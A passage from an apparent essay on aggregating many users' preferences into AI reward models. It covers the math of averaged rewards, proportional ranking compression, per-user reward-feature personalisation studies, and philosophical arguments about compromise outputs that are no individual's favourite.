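πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(uᵢ(y)/β),

where π₀ is the reference policy, β is the weight on the penalty, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to one. If we instead train one model on the weighted average of the utilities, with weights that add up to one, its best policy is

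π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp((w₁u₁(y) + … + wₙuₙ(y))/β) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ.

The second step works because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and powers of π₀ whose exponents add up to one multiply to give π₀. So maximising average reward with this penalty gives the normalised geometric mean of the users' individual best policies.

Suppose two users have equal weight, and their own policies give three outputs the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Taking the geometric mean of the two policies gives about (0.245, 0.3, 0.245), which rescales to (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). The middle output is now the most likely, although it isn't the most likely under either user's own policy. Drawing a user at random and following that user's policy gives the ordinary average, (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), which makes the first and third outputs the most likely.

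The difference grows as the penalty weakens. The table is based on the assumptions that the policies above are for β = 1 and that the reference model gives all three outputs equal probability. Each user's utility for the middle output is then 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| β | Favourite, in each user's own policy | Middle, in each user's own policy | Middle, in the policy for average reward | Middle, when drawing a user at random |
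|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 58% | 3% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 0.0001% | 97% | 0.0001% |

In the last row, each user's own model would give the middle answer about one time in a million, but the model trained on their average reward gives it almost every time. Each user still gets a higher expected utility from the shared model (about 0.61) than from a randomly drawn user's model (0.5).

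The blend favours the middle output only if that output's probability in the users' own policies exceeds the geometric mean of the probabilities at the two ends. If the policies were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), that mean would be about 0.26, which is higher than the middle output's 0.2, so the blend would still favour the end outputs.

A geometric mean also gives weight to strong objections, because an output that one user's model almost never produces becomes rare in the shared model, even if another user's model produces it most of the time. Suppose the second user's policy gives the first output a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1 and adds the difference to the third output. The blend then gives the first output a probability of 1.4%, compared with 30% if we draw a user at random.

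This result requires training on the true average of the users' utilities, which a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons may not learn. For example, if the two users always chose the output they preferred, the learned scores would tie and the trained policy would be the same as the reference policy, however much the users liked the middle output.

### Serving a population with a few models

A developer can also train several models and keep the disagreement between them. Halpern and colleagues list some ways to use such a set: show the user several answers, match each user to one model, pick a model at random for each question, or combine the answers into a consensus statement. Only the consensus statement is certain to bring back the problem of giving everyone the same output.

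How well a few models can represent many people is the subject of Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*. They treat each reward function as a ranking of outputs and compress n users' rankings into k representative ones. They consider three requirements, each of which applies for every whole number t from 1 to k:

- **Positions.** If at least t/k of the users place an output among their top ℓ, at least t of the k rankings must do so too.
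- **Pairs.** If at least t/k of the users prefer one output to another, at least t rankings must agree with them.
- **Coalitions.** If at least t/k of the users place the same set of outputs above all others, in whatever order, at least t rankings must do so too.

When ℓ = 1 and there are ten representative rankings, the first requirement means that any output that is the favourite of at least a tenth of users must be first in at least one ranking. The paper proves that the first and third requirements can always be met, and gives fast algorithms for each. The second is sometimes impossible to meet, for any k of two or more, once there are at least k + 2 users. All three can hold together when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the outputs lie on a line and each user likes them less the farther they are from that user's favourite. Preferences about answer length may often fit this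 pattern.

A representative ranking may not match any user's own ranking. In one of the paper's examples, four users rank six outputs, which form three pairs. Everyone puts the first pair on top, the second in the middle and the third at the bottom, but they disagree about the order within pairs. If F is one order and R the reverse, the users' rankings are FFF, FRR, RFR and RRF. The users split two to two on every pair, so two representative rankings must disagree with each other on all three. No two users disagree on all three, so at least one of the representative rankings matches no user's. For example, if one is FFF, the other must be RRR, which is not any user's ranking.

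These results assume that the developer has complete rankings from every user, which comparison datasets rarely contain. They also don't determine which model a given person should get.

### Learning one user's tastes

In Barreto and colleagues' guessing game, a player who could see each user before choosing scored every time. But a real system has to infer each user's tastes, and fitting a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people would provide.

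Barreto and colleagues avoid this with a *reward-feature model*, which gives each user a linear reward with the same features as everyone else's but different weights. A neural network learns the features from many raters' comparisons. The data must show which comparisons came from the same rater but needn't identify the rater. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples.

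They tested this on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly. Adjusting the final layer of an ordinary reward model to each user gave no clear improvement, apparently because training on pooled data had discarded the features that distinguish one user from another. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

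Their theory also suggests adding raters when collecting data, because more comparisons from the same raters leave an error that only new raters can remove.

#### A test with real people

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of model and test it on people. They recruited 28 volunteers and showed each of them 30 prompts, each with two answers to choose between. They used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know the test had two parts.

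They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That is a clear gain from 15 comparisons, especially since the features came from simulated users. But the test compared adapted answers only with the default, not with answers adapted to someone else, so part of the gain may come from changes most people would like.

Shenfeld and colleagues' other results come from simulations in which language models play the users. When each comparison was chosen to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights, 15 comparisons gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, answers based on five comparisons beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time, while answers that followed the participants' own written instructions did so 61.9% of the time. If that holds for real users, a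 system could learn more about what people want from a few of their choices than from their own descriptions.

However, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in answer quality.

#### How different the users must be

Kang tries to explain the mixed results by asking when comparisons from many users are enough to learn both the shared features and each user's weights. That depends on how diverse the users are. Suppose everyone in the data who likes short answers also likes informal ones, to the same degree. Their choices would show the combined value of the two features but not the value of each. A new user who wants short, formal answers would then be hard to serve, no matter how many comparisons the others had provided.

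Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change someone's best answer. Under this condition, a simple learner's total loss from recommending wrong answers stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When it learns from a dataset collected in advance, its expected loss shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset. In a simulation with ten users, most mistakes came early in a run of 400,000 rounds, which is consistent with the fixed limit.

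Kang also proves that without this diversity the total loss must keep growing, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. This result is of limited use because the paper's other assumptions appear to guarantee the diversity condition. The paper assumes a finite set of users, a closed and bounded class of models, and a minimum gap between each user's best answer and the next best. Under these assumptions, two models that give all users almost the same weights and rewards must recommend the same answers. The theorems also cover only a fixed set of users, so they do not show how well a system serves new users.

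#### Why accurate predictions may not be enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that reads a new user's comparisons and predicts that user's next choice without any fitting. They prove that a one-layer transformer can remain wrong about some users even after unlimited comparisons. The transformer averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers and applies a fixed linear formula to that average. But the relation between a user's weights and the average is nonlinear, so no linear formula can recover the weights for every user.

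Sun and colleagues say that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to a user from comparisons alone, but their proof covers only the simple transformer. Logistic regression can recover the user's weights from comparisons if the features are known and varied enough and the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In Sun and colleagues' model, adding the time people take to choose makes adaptation possible, because quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences.

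Even an accurate reward model for every user doesn't ensure that everyone gets a good policy. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, point out that some users' rewards are much harder to optimise than others, so those users can become a new underserved group. They tested this on simulated robots with scripted users who wanted different styles of movement. Their method saves the policies it trains for users with easier rewards and uses them as starting points for users with harder ones. Each user then gets the saved policy that scores best on their reward.

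Kim and Choi tested their method on a hopping robot, with 12 users who cared about its speed and height. Average satisfaction was 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative, and training took 1.1 hours instead of the 2.6 needed for ordinary separate optimisation. They didn't test language models, but in their robot tasks training for a varied population helped individual users, so policies could be personalised without training each one in isolation.

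### When a separate answer is worth having

Gârbacea argues that personalisation is a Pareto improvement because people with minority tastes get better service and nobody else gets worse service. That is true if the system knows what each user wants, but when it has to guess, a compromise can be better for everyone.

Suppose a system guesses whether a user prefers A or B and is right with probability q. The user's expected utility is q, and the compromise gives c, so guessing is better only if q is greater than c. On compound interest, where c is 0.75, a system that guessed right 70% of the time would give Ana and Ben 7.6 each, less than the 8 they get from the medium answer. On tenancy law, where the medium answer is poor, guessing helps Ana if it is right more than 30% of the time and Ben if it is right more than 22% of the time.

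With c = 0.75, a better system would send the short answer if it were more than 75% sure that the user resembles Ana, the long answer if it were more than 75% sure that the user resembles Ben, and the medium answer otherwise. This is the same condition as for a population, with the system's confidence in place of the size of each group. A system that serves one person at a time can therefore do best by sending an output that is certainly not that person's favourite. Gârbacea suggests asking the user when the system is unsure, which works if the question takes the user less time than it saves.

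#### Costs and limits

The computing needed to run many personalised models is probably not the main obstacle. Gârbacea notes that the S-LoRA system can serve thousands of small model adjustments from a single graphics processor. In a reward-feature model, each user needs only a short list of weights. The paper also cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and prediction tasks. The harder problem is that new users have provided no data, so they need a default that suits them before their tastes are known.

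Privacy is a more serious problem. A record of someone's choices can reveal their politics, health or finances even if the person never mentions them. Estimating a user's weights on their own device would reduce the risk, and Barreto and colleagues note that their method allows this. But the model that writes the answers still has to receive the weights in some form.

Personalisation can also give people what they prefer instead of what they need. A model that learns which opinions a user likes can keep repeating them, and Gârbacea warns that it could make people so comfortable with their present values that they stop revising them. It could also learn which arguments best persuade a particular person. Gârbacea proposes exposing users to a range of views and letting them inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. These safeguards are reasonable, but the paper includes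 no evidence of how well they work.

Gârbacea replies that aggregated models also influence people. In a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. This suggests that shared models can push people towards bland, neutral positions, though the figure doesn't separate the effect of pooling preferences from the effects of other parts of training.

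The case for personalisation is strongest for choices that affect only the person who receives the answer, such as length, tone and technical level. Gârbacea would personalise these freely, add safeguards for sensitive or value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. A system shouldn't satisfy a user's wish for instructions that would endanger other people, because those people would bear the risk. Applying the same rules to everyone also makes it easier to audit a system and hold its developer responsible.

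Someone has to set those limits for everyone. People disagree about which topics are sensitive and how much risk is acceptable, so the limits may be a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Gârbacea proposes setting them through open deliberation that people can contest, but this still aggregates people's preferences.

Some outputs are also inherently shared. A couple who want to eat together have to choose one restaurant, even if an assistant knows both partners' tastes perfectly. A public safety notice, the minutes of a meeting and a statement that a group intends to sign each need a single version too. If each member received the statement in their favourite wording, the group would no longer have a common statement.

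## Whether it is an objection that no one gets their favourite

When everyone has to share one output, personalisation can't give each person their favourite. If the aggregate optimum is then an option that nobody would have picked, critics may see a fault in the aggregate itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. An aggregate reward should serve actual people.
2. Its optimum can be something that no actual person would choose.
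3. When that happens, the reward serves a fictitious average person instead.

Gârbacea's complaint that aggregated training fully satisfies no one comes close to this argument.

### The fictitious average person

Take the two users with opposite favourites, and let the compromise C be worth 0.9 to each.

| Output | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.9** |
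| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column describes the fictitious person, who likes C best and is indifferent between A and B. The 0.9 in that column comes only from the utilities of two real people, who each get 0.9. An output can be a fictitious person's favourite and also be good for the real ones, so the third step doesn't follow from the first two.

The second step holds only for a user who chooses alone and can have anything on the list. If the choice is between C and the other user's favourite, each user picks C and is 0.9 better off. Each also prefers C to a coin toss between A and B. Each user would choose only their own favourite over C, and getting it would raise their utility by 0.1 and lower the other's by 0.9. Respect for people's own choices doesn't favour A either, since sending A overrides the second user's choice of B.

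The compromise can also leave someone with almost nothing. In the restaurant example, one partner valued the English restaurant at 0.95 and the other at 0.1, and it still had the highest total, 1.05. The second partner has a real grievance about getting so little, whether or not the restaurant is anyone's favourite. If the first partner came to like English food slightly more than Italian, the English restaurant would be somebody's favourite and the argument would no longer apply, but the second partner would still get 0.1.

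Whether an output is anyone's favourite depends partly on options that nobody receives. If A became unavailable, C would become the first user's favourite, but it would still be worth 0.9 to that user.

The argument does work against an aggregate that stops tracking real people's utilities, such as the utility of Jerison's representative consumer or a learned reward that selects a dominated output. Such an aggregate can rise even when everyone's utility falls.

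### Acts that are certain not to be best

Utilitarians can reply that it is sometimes right to choose an option that is certain not to be the best. Frank Jackson gave the standard example in 1991, and Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, examines what it proves. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for John's minor skin complaint. The first will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of the other two will cure John and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson concludes that Jill should prescribe the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

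If a complete cure is worth 1 to John, relief 0.9 and death 0, and the two risky drugs are equally likely to be the cure, the safe drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and each risky drug has 0.5. These are the same averages as in the table above, with John's two possible situations in place of the two users.

A second case, which goes back to a 1980 book by Donald Regan, fits the table without invented utilities. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with flood water on the way. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other.

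| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | **9** |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Dividing the numbers of miners saved by ten gives the utilities of A, C and B. The chance that the miners are in shaft A corresponds to the first user's weight. Blocking neither shaft saves the most miners on average when that chance is between 10% and 90%, just as C has the highest total when the weight is between 0.1 and 0.9.

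Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the right act is whichever would in fact turn out best, and that people may act on what is probably best when they can't be sure. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help here, because blocking neither shaft has no chance of being best. They also quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that facts about which act is best give only a ranking, while a choice under uncertainty depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. For example, speeding through a blind junction is wrong if there is a small risk of a collision, but may be fine if there is the same risk of hitting a muddy puddle, even though the ranking of outcomes is the same. For the same reason, the two users' rankings couldn't determine whether C should win.

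Fred Feldman rejects the verdict, insisting of a case with the same structure that the agent ought to do what would actually be best. Mason agrees with Jackson about the safe drug but concedes that the example alone won't persuade someone like Feldman. People use "right" in several senses, and Jill may later say that another drug would have been the right one. Each user can say something similar about C, since A would have been better for the first user and B for the second.

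If Jackson's verdict is correct, an option can be the right choice without being best from any single point of view. The case for C is also stronger in one respect than the case for the safe drug, because more information can't remove it while everyone has to share one output. An adviser who knew that the miners were in shaft A could tell the rescuers to block it, which would remove their reason for leaving both shafts open. But no adviser could discover that the first user is the real one, because both users are real.

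### When different people bear the outcomes

The arithmetic is the same, but John would bear every possible result of Jill's choice, whereas A gives one person everything and another nothing. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012) isolates this difference with two pairs of prospects that summing cannot distinguish.

Albert and Bob are ten-year-olds with badly impaired sight, and each has a utility of 0.8. A stranger can intervene to keep things as they are. If the stranger doesn't, one of two equally likely things will happen. In the first version, Albert either gains full sight, worth 1, or loses some of the sight he has. In the second version, the possible gain goes to Bob and the possible loss to Albert. Suppose the loss is 0.1, which is within the range they consider.

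| Without intervention | Albert, if things go well | Bob, if things go well | Albert, if things go badly | Bob, if things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert takes both risks | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bob may gain, Albert may lose | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Without intervention, the total in both versions is 1.8 or 1.5, for an average of 1.65, which is higher than the 1.6 that intervention guarantees. A utilitarian therefore would not intervene in either version. In the first, the stranger can tell Albert that not intervening was the best choice for him, even if it turns out badly. In the second, the stranger can say only that Albert ran the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that some losses justify intervention in the second version but not in the first.

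The two versions differ in each child's prospects. In the first, Albert's expected utility is 0.85 and Bob's is 0.8. In the second, Albert's is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.9, and Albert is certain to end up worse off than Bob. Neither giving extra weight to people who are worse off nor disliking unequal results separates the versions, because each possible result contains the same two utilities in both.

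Choosing C for two users therefore differs somewhat from prescribing the safe drug. Jill can tell John that she did the best she could for him, but nobody can tell the first user that, because A would certainly have been better for them. So part of the reason for choosing C must be the second user's interests.

However, this counts even more heavily against A. One alternative to summing that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey offer compares people's *claims*. A person's claim to an option is stronger the more they would gain from it, and the worse off they are than the people whose interests conflict with theirs. The first user would gain 0.1 from A over C, and would have 0.9 even under C. The second user's claim to C is stronger on both counts, because they would gain 0.9 from it and would have nothing under A.

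The miners case also involves a trade-off between people. If the rescuers guess which shaft to block, each of the ten miners has a 50% chance of survival. If they block neither, the lowest miner is sure to drown and the other nine are sure to survive. Kolodny and MacFarlane expect blocking neither to be acceptable under most moral theories, although they allow that it would not be under some extreme ones.

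### The separateness of persons

John Rawls made the best-known version of the complaint about different people in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid more pain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society by treating many people as though they were one, and so utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". His objection resembles the argument about the fictitious average person but is more careful. It concerns how a rule trades one person's losses against another's gains, whether or not the option the rule picks is anyone's favourite.

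Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that many arguments for utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's theorem, don't treat society as one big person. They then examine several possible reasons for treating trade-offs between people differently from trade-offs within a life.

One difference is that a patient who suffers at the dentist's is compensated by the benefit, while a person who suffers for someone else is not. Robert Nozick wrote of such a person that "his is the only life he has". Utilitarians answer that the people who would benefit also have only one life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts some uncompensated costs. David Brink notes that Rawls's own theory often requires such sacrifices from the wealthy.

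A ban on uncompensated losses would rule out all three outputs in the table. Compared with getting their favourite, each user loses 0.1 under C, while the second user loses 1 under A and the first user loses 1 under B. If the aim is to keep the largest loss small, C is the best choice. Moreover, Nozick is mainly concerned with sacrifices imposed on people, and sending C takes something from the first user only if that user was entitled to A. The second user would have an equally good claim to B.

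Another worry is that a sum treats people as interchangeable containers for utility. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent between them as between a $20 note and two tens. They think Connie is making a mistake, but one that utilitarians can avoid by regarding each person's well-being as a separate good. An art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others can likewise regret losing that particular painting. On this view, someone choosing between A and B should feel torn even though both total 1, and someone who sends C can regret that each user gets 0.1 less than they could have while still thinking it the right choice.

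A utilitarian may also ask what each user would choose before knowing which of the two they would be. With an even chance of being either, C has an expected utility of 0.9, and A and B have only 0.5 each. But this assumes what is in dispute, because it treats a conflict between two people as one person's gamble. Thomas Nagel objected to utilitarians choosing as if "all these lives are to be amalgamated into one life". Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, quotes this passage and finds that Nagel's discussion mixes two complaints: that a rule may ignore whether a person ran a risk for their own good, and that it may ignore whether people's claims compete. Otsuka makes both complaints against prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits the worse off the recipient is. Raising each utility to a power below 1 before adding, as some welfare functions do, would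 therefore not satisfy Otsuka.

### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a fair lottery can be better than a sure outcome with the same total. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the argument with one donated kidney and two patients who have an equal claim to it. *Randomization and Fairness* (Segal) gives a similar example with numbers that match outputs A and B. One policy gives the two people 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. Tossing a coin between the policies also gives an expected total of 1, so a sum rates all three options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

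Preferring the toss conflicts with expected utility theory, one of Harsanyi's premises. If A and B are equally good, and the toss always leads to one or the other, the theory makes the toss exactly as good as A. John Broome replies that the results are not the same, since getting a kidney after a fair draw differs from getting it without one. If the description of each result includes how fair the procedure was, a utilitarian can count unfair treatment as a harm and prefer the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is partly right but leaves open how to redescribe the results without contradiction. They favour a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake, so a 50% chance of a kidney might be worth more than half the value of a kidney.

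For the two users, Diamond's argument favours the toss over A alone or B alone. It gives no reason to prefer the toss to C when C is worth 0.9 to each, because C treats the users just as equally and gives each more. Even if a half chance of one's favourite were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, the toss would total 1.2, still below C's 1.8. At c = 0.4 the toss is better than C for both users even if chances have no value of their own, and Diamond's argument adds a reason to toss a coin instead of sending A.

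The hard case is the couple who value the compromise at 0.95 and 0.1. Tossing a coin between their favourites gives each an expected 0.5 and lowers the total only from 1.05 to 1. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey describe a similar medical choice. The first treatment leaves Albert at 0.95 and Bob at 0.65. The second uses a coin toss to decide which of them ends up at 1 and which at 0.6. Both treatments total 1.6. Someone who cares about equal chances has a reason to choose the second, while someone who cares only about equal results should choose the first.

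Philosophers disagree about whether equal chances matter in themselves. David Wasserman holds that they are valuable only as a way of ensuring and showing impartiality. Even if they do matter, Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that equal chances alone don't give the loser of a draw a good enough reason to accept the result. Among other things, the result must also be one that could easily have gone the other way. A coin toss meets this condition, but it leaves one partner with nothing, slightly less than the 0.1 the compromise would have provided.

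### Comparing individual complaints

T. M. Scanlon compares people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. In his Transmitter Room example, Jones has had an accident at a television station and will suffer severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts its broadcast of a football match that many people are enjoying. Scanlon thinks the station should help Jones however many are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to Jones's.

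Other critics reject adding up benefits across people for different reasons, and Henning divides them into two groups. The first, which includes John Taurek and Nozick, denies that benefits to several people amount to a greater good at all. The second, in which Henning puts Scanlon, accepts that it may be impersonally better to help more people but denies that this settles what to do.

A user's complaint against an output can be measured by how much more they would get from the alternative. Between A and C, the first user's complaint against C is 1 − c and the second user's complaint against A is c. The complaint against C is therefore weaker exactly when c is above 1/2, which is also when C has the higher total. With only two users, comparing complaints gives the same answer as adding gains and losses.

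The methods diverge when there are more people on one side. Suppose 99 users resemble the first user, one resembles the second, and C is worth 0.9 to everyone. A's average utility is 0.99, so maximising the sum selects A, the favourite of 99 people. But the lone user gets 0.9 less from A than from C, while each of the others gets only 0.1 less from C than from A. On Scanlon's approach the lone user has the strongest complaint, so everyone gets C, even though it is nobody's favourite.

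Derek Parfit suggested that people side with Jones because Jones is much worse off, and that we can explain this without giving up addition. In another of his examples, it would clearly be better to give a million children with cancer five more years of life each than to give one adult fifty more years. Extra weight for the worst off could justify choosing C for the hundred users, but the lone user's loss would have to count more than 11 times as much, point for point, as the others' gains. With 999 users on the other side, it would have to count more than 111 times as much, and with enough users no finite weight would be sufficient. Chappell and Meissner suspect that the remaining discomfort comes from people's poor grasp of very large numbers.

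Parfit also argued that refusing to add small benefits can leave everyone worse off. A community of just over a million people might choose, once for each member, between giving that member an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. If it chose the year each time because that sounds better, each person would gain one year, whereas choosing the minutes each time would give each person a million minutes, or nearly two years.

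The hundred users could face the same problem if they ask 100 questions and each of them is the lone objector once. If the assistant always follows the strongest complaint, it sends C every time and each user gets a total of 90, whereas each would get 99 if it always sent the majority's favourite. But this depends on everyone taking a turn as the objector. If the same person objects every time, always sending A gives them nothing, while always sending C gives them 90.

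Scanlon admitted he had no solution to the problem of aggregation, and *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) still describes it as one of the hardest problems for individualist theories.

Nagel proposed a simpler test, choosing the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. If we measure unacceptability by how far a user falls short of their favourite, the largest shortfall is 1 − c for C and 1 for both A and B. C therefore passes whenever it is worth anything to both users. The table compares the four approaches. The last two rows cover only single outputs, not the coin toss.

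| Approach | c = 0.9 | c = 0.4 | C worth 0.95 and 0.1 | 99 users against 1, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | C | A, B or a coin toss | C | A |
| Total and equal chances | C | Coin toss | C or a coin toss | A or C |
| Strongest complaint, comparing two outputs at a time | C | A or B | C | C |
| Nagel's test | C | C | C | C |

In the second row, the answer sometimes depends on how much total utility one would give up for equal chances. In the third row, C would also win at c = 0.4 if the worse-off user's complaint counted more than 1.5 times as much as the other user's. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's emphasis on the worse off might allow that weighting.

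All four approaches choose C when it is worth 0.9 to each of the two users. Nagel's test gives a different answer from the sum at c = 0.4, and both complaint-based approaches do so when 99 users are set against one. In those cases, these approaches choose an output that is nobody's favourite, although the sum is highest for one that is somebody's. Even for the couple with values of 0.95 and 0.1, the alternative to the compromise is a coin toss, which someone could support because it gives the second partner a fair chance. The dispute is over how to weigh one person's large loss against other people's small gains, and whether unequal chances are unfair.
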